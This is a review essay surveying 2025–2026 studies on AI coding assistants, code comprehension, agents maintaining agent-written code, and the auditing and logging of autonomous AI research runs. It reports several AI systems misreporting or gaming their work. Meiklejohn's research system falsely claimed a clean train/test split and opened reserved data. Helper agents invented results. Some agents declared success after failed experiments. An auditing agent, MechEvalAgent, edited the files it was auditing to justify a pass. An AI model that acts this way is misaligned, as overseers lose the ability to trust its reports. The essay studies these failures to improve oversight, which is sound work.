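*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to the problems that AI tools introduce into code. The researchers collected 302,579 changes from 6,299 public projects, each with an explicit sign that an AI tool had helped write it, such as the tool's name in the list of authors. They scanned the code before and after each change to find new problems, then checked whether each problem remained in the latest version of the project. Of the roughly 465,000 problems they tracked, 22.7% were still there.

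About 9% of the changes introduced problems that the scanners could detect, and those changes introduced an average of 17 or 18 each. Nearly 90% of the problems were code smells, such as unused variables or an instruction to ignore every error, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. The AI-assisted changes removed slightly more code smells than they added, about 440,000 against 433,000, but they added about three security problems for every two they removed.

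Problems introduced more than nine months earlier were no less likely to survive than those less than three months old (22.8% against 21.3%). If maintainers kept repairing problems at a steady rate, far fewer of the old ones would remain. Projects seem to fix most problems early and leave the rest unfixed, but this is only suggestive because the two age groups come from different projects and periods.

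Liu and colleagues did not compare AI-assisted changes with human ones, so the survival rate doesn't show whether people would have done better. They left out the comparison because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, which makes it hard to find a reliable sample of purely human changes. When two of the researchers manually checked 99 of the problems the scanners had reported, about 14% were not real.

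### What people learn while an AI writes the code

Unlike these studies, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) asked developers what they knew about their code. In this randomised trial at Anthropic, 52 developers had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Trio lets a program do several things at once, and one task was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Half of the developers could use a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind the library and on reading and finding errors in code that used it.

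The developers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap was widest on finding errors. The developers without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent a lot of time writing questions, up to 11 minutes in one case.

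Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
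| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The people in the first and fourth rows worked in almost the same way, except that those in the fourth row asked questions about the code after it was finished. They took about four and a half minutes longer and scored more than twice as high. This is the closest the trial comes to testing whether people can recover an understanding of work an AI has already done, and the result is encouraging. But the fourth row includes only two people, who chose to ask those questions themselves and may have been more curious or more skilled to begin with.

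Other trials support the idea that how people use AI matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised later scores on a test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain remained a week later. A set of trials with 1,222 participants instead found a loss of 0.42 standard deviations, equivalent to a fall from the 50th percentile to about the 34th. In both cases, people who asked for explanations or hints did better than people who asked for finished answers, but as in the Anthropic trial, participants chose for themselves which to ask for.

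### Changing code without getting to know it

Taking over someone else's program differs from learning a new library, and *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing it. At Oregon State University, 15 graduate students each added two features to an unfamiliar sports website of about 3,800 lines. They had 30 minutes for each feature and used GitHub Copilot only for the second. After each feature, they answered questions about the code, including what the website would do if someone removed a particular block.

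With Copilot, the students finished the first part of the work in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, up from 4.2. Their scores on the questions went from 52% to 48%, which is no real change. They had spent half an hour with the same website by then, so some improvement would have been natural. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in the first solution Copilot offered, and scored 5 out of 15 on the questions.

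As with the papers that adapted the Riemann proof, a correct modification is weak evidence of a person's understanding when an AI may have made it. The students' answers to the questions are better evidence.

Qiao and colleagues also recorded what the students did with Copilot. The eight who understood the code best switched from writing code to looking through the surrounding code about 11 times each, while the other seven did so about twice. The weaker group spent nearly a quarter of its time reading Copilot's answers, three times the stronger group's share. Looking through the code may help people understand it, or may just be more common among people who already do. With 15 students, the study is too small to rule out a moderate effect of Copilot on understanding, in either direction.

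*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports a November 2026 experiment in which developers understood code they had generated with AI less well than code they had written themselves. Their own ratings of their understanding agreed with the measurements. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done". Another said that human-written code was easier to understand, but the example they gave, some unfamiliar code from the experiment, was also AI-generated. They had found it easier to follow than the code they had generated themselves, perhaps because this time they had sat down to read it.

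Not understanding AI-written code often causes problems later, when someone has to change it. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) is based on 621 diary entries by 207 students at Karlstad University in Sweden. Over eight weeks, teams of four to six built a health app with features such as step counting and mood tracking. Some students pasted in AI-written code that worked, then found in a later two-week stage that they couldn't change it because they didn't understand even its basic syntax. Others asked the AI about fragments of code without showing it the rest of the program, and got answers that didn't fit.

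Ahmad also reports that students tended to rely on AI for the parts they knew least about, where they were also least able to notice its mistakes. This gave them less practice at reading code and tracing errors, so they became no better at noticing. Telling students to check the AI's work does little for those who don't yet know enough to check it. Some students avoided the problem by rewriting generated code in their own way before adding it to the project. The diaries show how comprehension debt can build up, but not how common it is. They also don't show how much there would have been without AI, since every team was free to use it.

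Professionals describe the same mix of benefits and drawbacks. In the survey reported in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of respondents said AI had significantly helped them learn, and the same percentage named reduced understanding of generated code as a challenge. The survey collected respondents' opinions and did not test what they knew.

### Same code, different knowledge

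Borg and colleagues found that AI-assisted code was no harder to extend, while the comprehension studies found that people who use AI often know less about what they produce. Both can be true because engineers can differ in how well they know the same code. Suppose two companies have identical code for rounding a bill. At one, the engineer who wrote it still works there and can change it in ten minutes. At the other, an AI wrote it, and the engineer needs a day to learn it first. A code-quality scanner would give both programs the same score, and a newcomer would need a day with either.

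Borg's experiment was designed to compare the code, and everyone in its second phase was new to that code, so it didn't measure what the original developers had learned while writing it. Shen and Tamkin tested the developers who wrote the code but didn't ask anyone else to extend it. If both results hold, AI assistance harms a team most when the developers who wrote the code would also have maintained it, and least when someone else was going to take it over anyway.

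The studies also cover very different lengths of time. Participants in the experiments worked for between half an hour and a few hours, which is too short for much code to accumulate. He et al. observed projects for months, and the growth in code accounted for much of what they found. A team can therefore have more code that is no worse line by line, yet know less about each part of it.

Nearly all these results come from tools that are now old. Borg's participants mostly used assistants that complete code or answer questions, and the developers in the Anthropic trial used GPT-4o. Newer agents write better code, which should be easier for others to maintain, but they also need much less input from the person using them. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from agents, because using a chat assistant at least required them to think about what to ask. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026)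 reports that coding agents made people more productive but harmed their understanding.

### When agents inherit agents' code

Patel and colleagues tested code that agents had written on their own. They started with 1,377 tasks from real software projects in which developers had changed existing functions. They deleted the contents of those functions, had an agent rewrite them from a description, and kept only the versions that passed all the tests the original code had passed. The same agent then had to make the developers' next change twice, once starting from its own version and once from the human one.

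The four models, which date from 2025 and early 2026, did worse with agent-written code than with human-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and task collection. The largest drop was from 45.2% of tasks solved to 32.0%. In 454 cases the agent succeeded with only one of the two versions, and in 64% of those it was the human version. The average drop was largest for reorganising code, at 8 percentage points, compared with 4 for fixing bugs. Patel and colleagues ran each case only once, so some of these differences are due to chance, but chance alone is unlikely to produce so many results in favour of the human versions.

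The usual measures of code quality mostly failed to explain the gap. The clearest signs of trouble were small differences in how the agent's version checked inputs and handled errors. In the billing program, for example, the original code might treat an empty discount field as zero, while an agent's version stops with an error. Both pass the tests if no test includes an empty field. A later change that relies on empty fields counting as zero would then fail only with the agent's version.

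Pan (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, studied longer sequences of changes. Pan ran each of 1,996 later tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. The share of tasks that agents solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work, and it was lower for all ten combinations of coding system and model. But Pan attributes most of the drop to tests that the agent's earlier changes had already broken, and little of it to code that was harder to work with.

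The two explanations are compatible. Patel and colleagues discarded every version that failed an old test, so the broken tests that Pan describes could not have caused the drop they measured. That leaves changes in behaviour that no test covered. In both studies, the main problem seems to be that agents change what a program does while working on something else, and much less that they write messy code. Carlini's agents had the same problem near the end of the C compiler project, when new features kept breaking old ones.

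Tidy code still has some value for agents. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared clean and untidy versions of the same programs on 33 tasks. Agents were equally likely to finish the tasks in both versions, but left a smaller footprint in the clean one. A team also can't safely leave all the understanding to agents, because *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents, too, can struggle to understand code.

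Nobody seems to have run an experiment yet on the billing company's situation, in which people take over a program that agents wrote alone. Patel and colleagues considered having people make the second change, but left this out because they would have had to recruit many developers. Borg and colleagues needed 449 volunteers to get 151 usable solutions. A realistic experiment would also have to let the participants use agents, as the engineer would, and their speed and test results would then depend largely on the agents. To find out what the participants had understood, researchers would have to take the agents away and ask the participants what the program will do in a case they haven't run, such as an invoice with an empty discount field.

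## Auditing research that AI agents did unattended

An agent's research run usually ends in a paper, which readers can't test by running it, as they could a program. They have to work out whether the experiments support the conclusions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) made an unusually thorough attempt to do this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took questions from two research papers that were not yet public, gave each question to an agent, and asked the researchers who wrote the papers to review the agent's answer like a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same problem.

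### Two papers that experts rejected

One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. The alarm has to sound when a model becomes less accurate on new data, but not when the data change without making it less accurate. It has to work before anyone knows the right answers.

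In each run, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own model use, and GPU time for experiments. The organisers fixed a software bug, extended the original deadline by a day, and asked for rewrites of both papers because the first versions were unreadable. The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments. The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1.

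Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the alarm paper, found that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and, when none worked, concluded that no such signal could. In Nguyen's experience the signals it tried do fail, so the agent was probably right about those, but its tests didn't justify a conclusion about the rest. The paper also proposed a simpler alarm and described it in two incompatible ways. Nguyen recognised both versions from earlier papers by other people. An outsider might have noticed the contradiction, but would probably have thought the alarm was new. The alarm scored 0.76 on data the agent had altered artificially but only 0.60 on real changes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

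David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute found a different kind of mistake in the personality paper. The agent had trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. A model trained on formal letters will write "furthermore" more often, so its formality score goes up even if only its vocabulary has changed. Africa also noted that the agent seemed to have hand-picked its five main traits, and that the results did not hold when it expanded the set to ten.

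Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and the code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Seven of the collaborators they surveyed beforehand had expected selective reporting. Helper agents did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five.

The agents had also asked for AI reviews of their drafts, and these raised many of the points that Nguyen and Africa later made. But the reviews listed serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa found the resulting prose so hedged that it often hid what the agent had done. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, which could mean either that it judged the drafts well or that it would have rejected any draft.

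The papers also contained a finding that Africa thought was significant. Earlier work had shown that a model trained on a narrow set of harmful answers can start to behave badly in general. The agent found that training a model only on the style of such answers did not have this effect. But Africa suspected that the agent had failed to produce bad behaviour at all largely because its training sets were small, so the finding needs a better experiment before anyone relies on it.

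The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. Some of the organisers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge all this. They published the reviews but withheld some logs because one of the original papers was still unpublished. When they repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made most of the same mistakes, but it found a real dataset to work with.

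### Reports that did not match the code

The agents in the shadow evaluations at least described their experiments honestly. *Science at LLM Speed* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes two sets of reports that contradicted the code behind them. Christopher Meiklejohn, a software researcher, wanted a program that could recognise songs by the band Goose during a live show. He had an AI system do the research. It proposed experiments, wrote and ran the code, interpreted the results and chose what to do next without his approval. Early results looked good, so the system moved on to studying the band's improvisation, and he let it continue.

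*The Safeguards Have to Run* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a system that was told to keep its training and test data separate and reported a clean split, even though the same recordings appeared in both sets. The system was learning to tell whether two recordings were of the same song, and it divided pairs of recordings at random between training and testing. With 100 recordings, for example, each one belongs to 99 pairs. If 80% of the pairs go to training, each recording appears there about 79 times, and almost certainly every recording in the test also appears in training. A good score may then only show that the system recognises those recordings. Correcting the split lowered the score, though some useful signal remained.

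A later experiment tried to detect open-ended improvisation. When the system had no data on where the written part of a song ended, it treated the first and last 90 seconds as composed and everything in between as improvised, so half of a three-minute written opening would count as improvisation. Meiklejohn asked for a test on 44 performances that hadn't been used to choose the detector's settings. Six were too short for the method, and on the other 38 the detector repeatedly labeled changes within composed passages as improvisation. He had already described the detector on a public web page, which he took down before starting again.

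Meiklejohn wrote down a stricter method for the second attempt, which ruled out fixed 90-second sections and reserved all 25 recordings of five songs for one final test. The system's first code used 90-second sections anyway. It also opened 22 of the 25 reserved recordings while it was still choosing its method, because only a label in a data file protected them. Meiklejohn stopped after about a week, but he had already put two draft posts online and sent listening exercises to friends. Eleven days later, an inventory found 1,120 leftover files from the two attempts in shared storage. A newer line of research had already used 131 of them, though removing them barely changed its results.

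In an overview of the series, Meiklejohn says that both attempts came with "clean code, persuasive charts, and conclusions that sounded finished". He has a PhD and knew why test data must stay unseen, but he relied on the reports because he thinks a system that needs someone to reconstruct every run has only "automated the production of work for a human auditor". He wants the system to enforce its own rules, for example by locking reserved data and stopping when the code contradicts the written method.

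This would have prevented most of what went wrong, and it takes far less work than an audit. But a program can enforce only the rules someone thought to write down. Software can check that no section is exactly 90 seconds long, but someone who knows the music has to judge whether the sections used instead separate composition from improvisation. According to the overview, the system still misinterpreted the audio at a later stage of the project, even though every check passed.

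### What a finished paper hides

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, observed similar failures as they happened. They had AI agents attempt four machine-learning papers from idea to final text, using Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and Claude Code for the experiments and writing. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced one of the 48 papers accepted, out of 254 valid submissions, by Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI first author. Six kinds of failure recurred, and the last column of the table lists ways an auditor might notice each one.

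| Failure | Example | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Falling back on training data | Installing a familiar version of a library despite instructions to search for the newest | Compare the instructions with the installed software |
| Drifting from the plan | Replacing the planned method with a simpler one when training ran too slowly | Compare the plan with the training code |
| Forgetting earlier decisions | Making up new settings instead of using the planned ones | Compare settings across the code |
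| Declaring success too soon | Reporting success after experiments that had clearly failed | Read the raw logs |
| Knowing too little about the field | Testing an idea against a standard method that was performing 95% below its published level | Look up the published results |
| Poor judgement about experiments | Running an experiment only once, so that chance could explain the result | Ask someone who designs such experiments |

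An auditor can often find a swapped method by comparing two files, but the swap may not be apparent from the finished paper. Trehan and Chopra traced many of the false claims of success to agents that judged an experiment by reading another agent's summary instead of the raw logs. Meiklejohn made a similar mistake by relying on reports. Trehan and Chopra observed only four projects, used models from 2025, and did not count how often each failure occurred.

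Newer models still make some of these mistakes. The research group Epoch AI gave six of them 11 tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one task in which GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who saw only the percentages might have believed this, but reading the unfinished outputs would have revealed the mistake.

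Epoch tested six newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. The agents in the shadow evaluations also settled on an approach too early, and their reviewers had trouble finding what mattered. The models Epoch tested are much stronger than Opus 4.8, so these problems have persisted through several rounds of improvement.

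Inflated claims are easier to catch when there is a number to compare them with. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Owen and Bye conclude that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D but will claim that it can.

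### An agent that audits other agents

Agents could do part of an audit, since much of it is comparing files and rerunning code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an auditing agent called MechEvalAgent and tried it on mechanistic interpretability, the study of which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. It checks coherence by comparing the plan, code, results and conclusions with one another. It checks reproducibility by running the code and repeating the experiment without access to the report, because an agent that has seen the expected result may fabricate it. It checks generality by trying the finding on another model, new data or a related task.

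Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 pieces of research, 20 by agents and 10 by people. Human experts worked through the same checklists and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them and reported 51 that the experts had missed. In one project, the report gave a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 when it repeated the experiment. Bai and colleagues looked into the difference and found that the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the research agent hadn't mentioned. In another project, the research agent wrote that its results strongly supported its hypothesis, although the part of the network it had identified retained −4.2% of the original performance.

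The experts also found problems that MechEvalAgent missed. For example, one report presented a single neuron's effect as an average over a set of tasks, when the figure came from only one task. MechEvalAgent's agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45% when Bai and colleagues prevented it from running code, whether it could read everything or only the report.

MechEvalAgent's own work also needs checking. In early runs it sometimes edited the files it was auditing to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. It also quietly altered code it was supposed to copy exactly. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and began tracking every change. Stricter instructions nearly eliminated the problem, but an auditor that has to follow instructions and interpret evidence will never be as dependable as the kernel that checks a Lean proof.

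The evidence that its verdicts are right is also fairly weak. The experts were three of the paper's own authors, and each project had only one reviewer. They rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5. But each audit ran three times and counted a failure if any run reported one, which catches more real problems but also produces more false alarms. Many of its disagreements with the experts concerned repetitive code, which is untidy but doesn't make a finding wrong. An earlier post by the developers, *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), lists how to evaluate the evaluators as an unsolved problem and says that the part of the system that designs tests of generality "often misses the point".

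Meiklejohn suggests asking what information a check adds that the original process didn't have, what unfavourable result it could give, and which claim that result would disprove. Rerunning an experiment on the full dataset is a strong check by this standard, while asking a second model to read the same report is a weak one, especially if both models tend to miss the same errors. Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work, so an agent may be a poor judge of research by another copy of itself. Planting known errors in sound research and counting how many an automatic auditor finds would be a more direct test of the auditor.

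### What an audit needs and what it costs

Missing material can prevent an audit. More than 90% of the 30 projects that MechEvalAgent examined had at least one reproducibility failure, and the human projects had them too. One lacked the code for experiments that its paper reported, and another included a file that wouldn't open. If a result depends on a choice such as using only the first 20 examples, the auditor also needs the original data to find out how much the choice matters.

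Auditors also need records of abandoned attempts. The logs of the alarm project show that the agent tried six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours. The agent on the personality project had set aside 42 hours for exploring ideas but settled on one after five hours. Both agents had time and money left to try again. Stopping this early considerably weakens their negative results, because an idea that fails one quick test on a small dataset may still be right.

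Discarded attempts matter even more when a result is positive. Suppose an agent tries 20 useless methods, each with a 5% chance of looking successful by luck. The chance that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the paper describes only that one, a reader can't tell that it was the best of 20. Human researchers seldom write up their failures, but an agent's logs can record its failed attempts automatically if someone arranges to keep the logs.

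Checking also takes a lot of time. Bai and colleagues' experts needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, and often more than three for human projects. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour for an agent's project and about an hour for a human one. Both were checklist audits of whether the code runs, the numbers match and the finding carries over to new cases. Judging whether a paper answers its question takes much longer. Kirgis and colleagues say a shadow evaluation takes days of an expert's time, which is why they could study only two papers. Seven more people helped analyse the logs.

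The agents were cheap by comparison. The alarm project used about 40% of its $3,000 model budget and the personality project just over a third, so each spent between $1,000 and $1,250, plus GPU time. If an expert's time costs $100 an hour, two eight-hour days of reviewing cost $1,600, more than either project spent on the model. A laboratory that ran 100 such projects a month would need 200 days of expert reviewing, or about ten people working full time. Automatic checks could reject projects whose code doesn't run or whose numbers don't match. But both agents in the shadow evaluations supplied code to reproduce every result, and people who had worked on the same questions were still needed to see what was wrong with their papers.

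## Recording decisions while the agent works

Suppose an agent has five days to test a new method for predicting which patients will soon be back in hospital, using records from four hospitals. On day two it drops hospital D. At the other three, the method improves accuracy by 4, 5 and 3 percentage points, so the agent reports an average gain of 4. At D, accuracy had fallen by 6 points, so including it would have reduced the average gain to 1.5.

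Dropping D may have been reasonable. A third of its patients have no discharge date, so nobody can tell how soon those patients came back. But the agent may also have dropped D because the result was bad, and anyone who wants to use the method needs to know why the agent dropped it.

The agent's log contains everything it did, in order. Its thousands of lines include a command that counts missing dates, a test result of −6, and an edit that removes one of four hospitals from a list. Nothing marks the edit as important, so a reader would have to suspect a problem before finding it. The final report is easier to read, but it may mention only that the agent used records from three hospitals, which is true but omits the fourth. A structured record would have a separate entry for the decision to exclude that hospital, with the reason, the alternatives, and links to the results it affected.

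### A research package in four layers

In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the research paper with a folder of linked files, which they call an agent-native research artifact. An agent could still generate a paper from the folder for anyone who wants one.

They argue that papers leave out failed attempts and practical details that later researchers need. In 24,008 agent runs from the evaluation group METR, the runs that never reached the target score used 90.2% of the money, and the next agent has to repeat those failures if nobody tells it about them. An AI judge also found that 23 machine-learning papers fully specify only 45.4% of the 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing them.

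The folder has four layers:

| Layer | Contents | In the hospital project |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | The problem, the claims, the plan for each experiment and the reasons for design choices | The claim that the method gains 4 points |
| Code | Programs, settings and software versions | The program that trains the model, and its list of hospitals |
| Exploration graph | A branching history of questions, decisions, experiments, dead ends and changes of direction | The decision to drop D |
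| Evidence | Raw results and logs | The accuracy at each hospital, including D |

Each claim has a number, a status such as "supported" or "testing", a condition that would disprove it, and a list of the experiments behind it, identified by number. The entry for an experiment names the claim it tests and describes the procedure, but the exact results are only in the evidence layer. A reader can follow links from a claim to its experiments and then to the raw results, and other links lead to the code. A simple program can check for broken links. Keeping the results separate also lets someone give an agent the plan and the code without the results, so that the agent can't copy them when it repeats the experiment.

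Liu and colleagues kept their own project in this format. After they added material to some packages, agents got worse at answering questions about failed attempts. An agent suggested trimming the code, expecting accuracy to recover to about 80%, but it stayed at 57.5%. The entry for this dead end gives the idea, the result and the lesson that even 200 extra lines of text can make the record of failures too hard to find. An ordinary paper would probably have left all this out.

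In the hospital project, the entry for day two would record the decision to drop hospital D, the reason (missing dates), and the alternatives, such as keeping only patients with complete dates. It would also link to the count of missing dates and to the experiment behind the 4-point claim. Someone who starts from that claim could then find the decision to drop hospital D in a few steps, even if they didn't suspect a problem.

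### Who fills in the record

Researchers seldom keep such records by hand, so Liu and colleagues wrote the Live Research Manager, a set of instructions that an ordinary coding agent can follow in the background. The manager waits until the end of each session, then reads the conversation, tool output and code changes, and files each important event under one of seven types, such as a decision or a dead end.

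Observations that don't fit a type yet go into a holding area. The manager turns one into a formal entry once there is a sign that the matter is settled. The sign may be that the researcher explicitly agreed with the observation, commented on an experiment that tested it, or moved on and didn't return to it for five turns, or that later work depends on it. If two observations conflict, the manager keeps both and asks the researcher to decide.

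Every event also gets one of four tags: the researcher's own idea, the agent's suggestion, an action the agent took by itself, or a suggestion the researcher revised. A suggestion keeps its tag until the researcher explicitly confirms it. If the entry about hospital D is tagged as an action the agent took by itself, an auditor knows no person approved it.

This works best when a researcher and an agent take turns. In an autonomous run, nobody is there to confirm or revise entries, so nearly all of them get one of the two machine tags, and the tags no longer help a reader find the decisions that need attention. Moving on to another topic also means much less when the agent does it alone.

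### Tests with agents as readers

Liu and colleagues first tested whether agents could find information in the packages. They asked 450 questions about the 23 papers and seven programming tasks. One group of agents had the packages, and the other had the published paper and, where available, its code. The seven tasks had no published paper, so for those the second group had an AI-written paper instead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers.

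| Questions about | Score with the package | Score with the paper and code |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stated in the paper | 95.6% | 80.8% |
| Settings and other practical details | 92.6% | 67.8% |
| Failed attempts | 81.4% | 15.7% |
| All questions | 93.7% | 72.4% |

Much of this gap exists because the packages contain more information. Liu and colleagues built them partly from the experts' lists of requirements and from transcripts of earlier runs, which the other agents never saw. The fairest comparison is on facts stated in the 23 real papers, where the scores were 96.7% and 89.8%. The layout itself probably helps, but by much less than the overall gap.

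In a second test, agents tried to reproduce results from 15 of the papers. They met 64.4% of the requirements with the packages and 57.4% without, with harder tasks counting for more. Agents did better with the packages on eight papers and worse on two. But the experts' lists were also the basis for grading, so agents with the packages had an organised version of the marking scheme.

In the third test, which is the most interesting for the record of failures, agents had up to eight hours to improve on a known solution to each of five open-ended tasks. Some of them could read a record of what earlier agents had tried. Those agents made useful progress sooner on all five tasks and finished ahead on three. On one task, an agent without the record tried an approach that the record listed as a dead end. It first tried the approach after 19 minutes, gave up on it, and tried it again more than five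 hours later because it had forgotten the first attempt.

On the other two tasks, the record seems to have held the agent back. In one, the agent stuck to a design recommended in the record, while the agent without the record had a better idea that wasn't in it. The record helped an older, weaker model on both tasks. A list of dead ends can also discourage people from ideas that deserve another try, particularly if the first agent gave up too quickly, as the agents in the shadow evaluations did.

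Liu and colleagues also planted 115 errors in the packages to test an auditing agent that reads each package without running code. The agent found 95, including every claim that cited a non-existent experiment and every claim that recommended an approach listed elsewhere as a dead end. But it missed most of the experiments that pointed to a non-existent claim, and in 17 of the 23 packages it rounded its overall score up just enough to accept the work. The planted errors were all gaps, contradictions or exaggerations that a careful reader could find from the package alone. A false reason for dropping hospital D would pass this kind of audit if it agreed with everything else in the record.

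### Whether the timing matters

Liu and colleagues argue that someone has to record the links between decisions, evidence and claims during the work, because "post-hoc reconstruction from archived transcripts loses these causal chains". This is plausible in the case of the hospital log, where the count of missing dates, the bad result and the edit to the list may be hours apart, and a reader can't tell from their order alone whether the count or the result led to the edit.

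Their tests don't support the argument, though, because they compiled all the packages afterwards. If anything, the results count against it, since agents answered 81.4% of the questions about failed attempts using packages that other agents had reconstructed from old transcripts. Those questions were mostly about what earlier agents had tried and how it failed, so the reasons for choices may still be harder to recover. But the Live Research Manager also has to infer the links from a transcript, just as a later reader would, although it does so at the end of the session instead of months later.

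Waiting can still lose information that was never in the transcript, because the researcher may forget why they agreed to something or the agent may overwrite a file. A more important advantage of an early record is that its author doesn't yet know the result. If the agent writes on day two that D is unusable, before testing the method on it, the reason can't have been invented to excuse a bad result. A manager that reads the log that evening already knows the result. The case for early recording is therefore much stronger for entries written before the outcome is known than for entries that a second agent infers from a transcript a few hours later.

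### Returning to a finished run

All the readers in these tests were agents, but Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) began *Atlas* by interviewing people. The 12 researchers and research engineers they spoke to use agents almost every day, some for runs of more than 19 hours, and the interviews revealed three difficulties.

The researchers struggled to find out what the agent had chosen and why. One watched an agent discard promising hypotheses without visible reasoning. Another found by accident that an experiment had used 20 samples instead of 2,000. A third confirmed that the agent had followed the plan, but later found a coding error that changed the result. This difficulty also affected how much work people were willing to give an agent. When an agent laid out its options with reasons, one researcher followed its first recommendation about 80% of the time.

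They also had trouble understanding what the outputs showed as a whole. To make patterns visible, a neuroscientist built a table by hand, with brain areas as rows, task stages as columns and a verdict on a hypothesis in each cell. Finally, they struggled to connect the work to its original goal. Written plans left many choices open, so an agent could follow its plan and still drift from the question. One researcher kept the goals in a file that the agent had to consult at every review.

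Atlas displays a finished run as a tree with the research goal at its root. Each node is one turn of the agent's work, and clicking it opens a card that describes what the agent did, how the step was meant to serve the goal and which artifacts it produced. Branches show which directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, with the reasons it gave. Hospital D would appear as a ruled-out branch next to the experiment on the other three hospitals.

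A separate set of views shows the artifacts, which are papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings. A researcher can arrange them as a list, a timeline, clusters by topic, a table, a two-axis plot, or a graph of which items support, test or contradict one another. Items selected in one view stay selected in the others, so researchers keep their place when they switch. Each artifact links to the step that produced it and back to the goal.

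### What 14 researchers thought of Atlas

In the user study, 14 researchers each submitted two questions from their own work, and an agent spent an average of 84 minutes on each. A typical run left about 170 artifacts, mostly papers the agent had found. The researchers reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat window and a file viewer, spending about 20 minutes on each.

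On a seven-point scale, the median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. The median for making sense of the outputs was 6.0 with Atlas and 4.0 without it. The improvement in connecting the work to the goal was smaller, and five people gave both workspaces the same rating. Reported workload fell from 12.0 to 8.8 out of 20 with Atlas. Three people found it easier to stay oriented in the ordinary workspace, mostly because they were still learning Atlas.

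The chat log in the ordinary workspace contained the same rejected and postponed directions as the tree, but people often failed to notice them there. In Atlas, eight of the 14 people treated these directions as a list of things to try next. Layout seems to matter a great deal even when the information is the same, so changing how existing logs are laid out could make them easier to understand.

But Suh and colleagues measured opinions. They did not test whether people could correctly say why the agent made a decision, or whether they found more of its mistakes. Researchers who feel they understand a run may be wrong, and a clear diagram could make them overconfident. The runs in the ordinary workspace also happened to be larger, averaging 190 artifacts against 151, which may have made reviewing them feel like more work.

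Atlas exposed a mistake for one of the six participants who kept using it for about a week. The participant had understood from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had never managed to retrieve the intended dataset. This failure had been in the log all along, much like the edit that removed hospital D.

### Replaying a project

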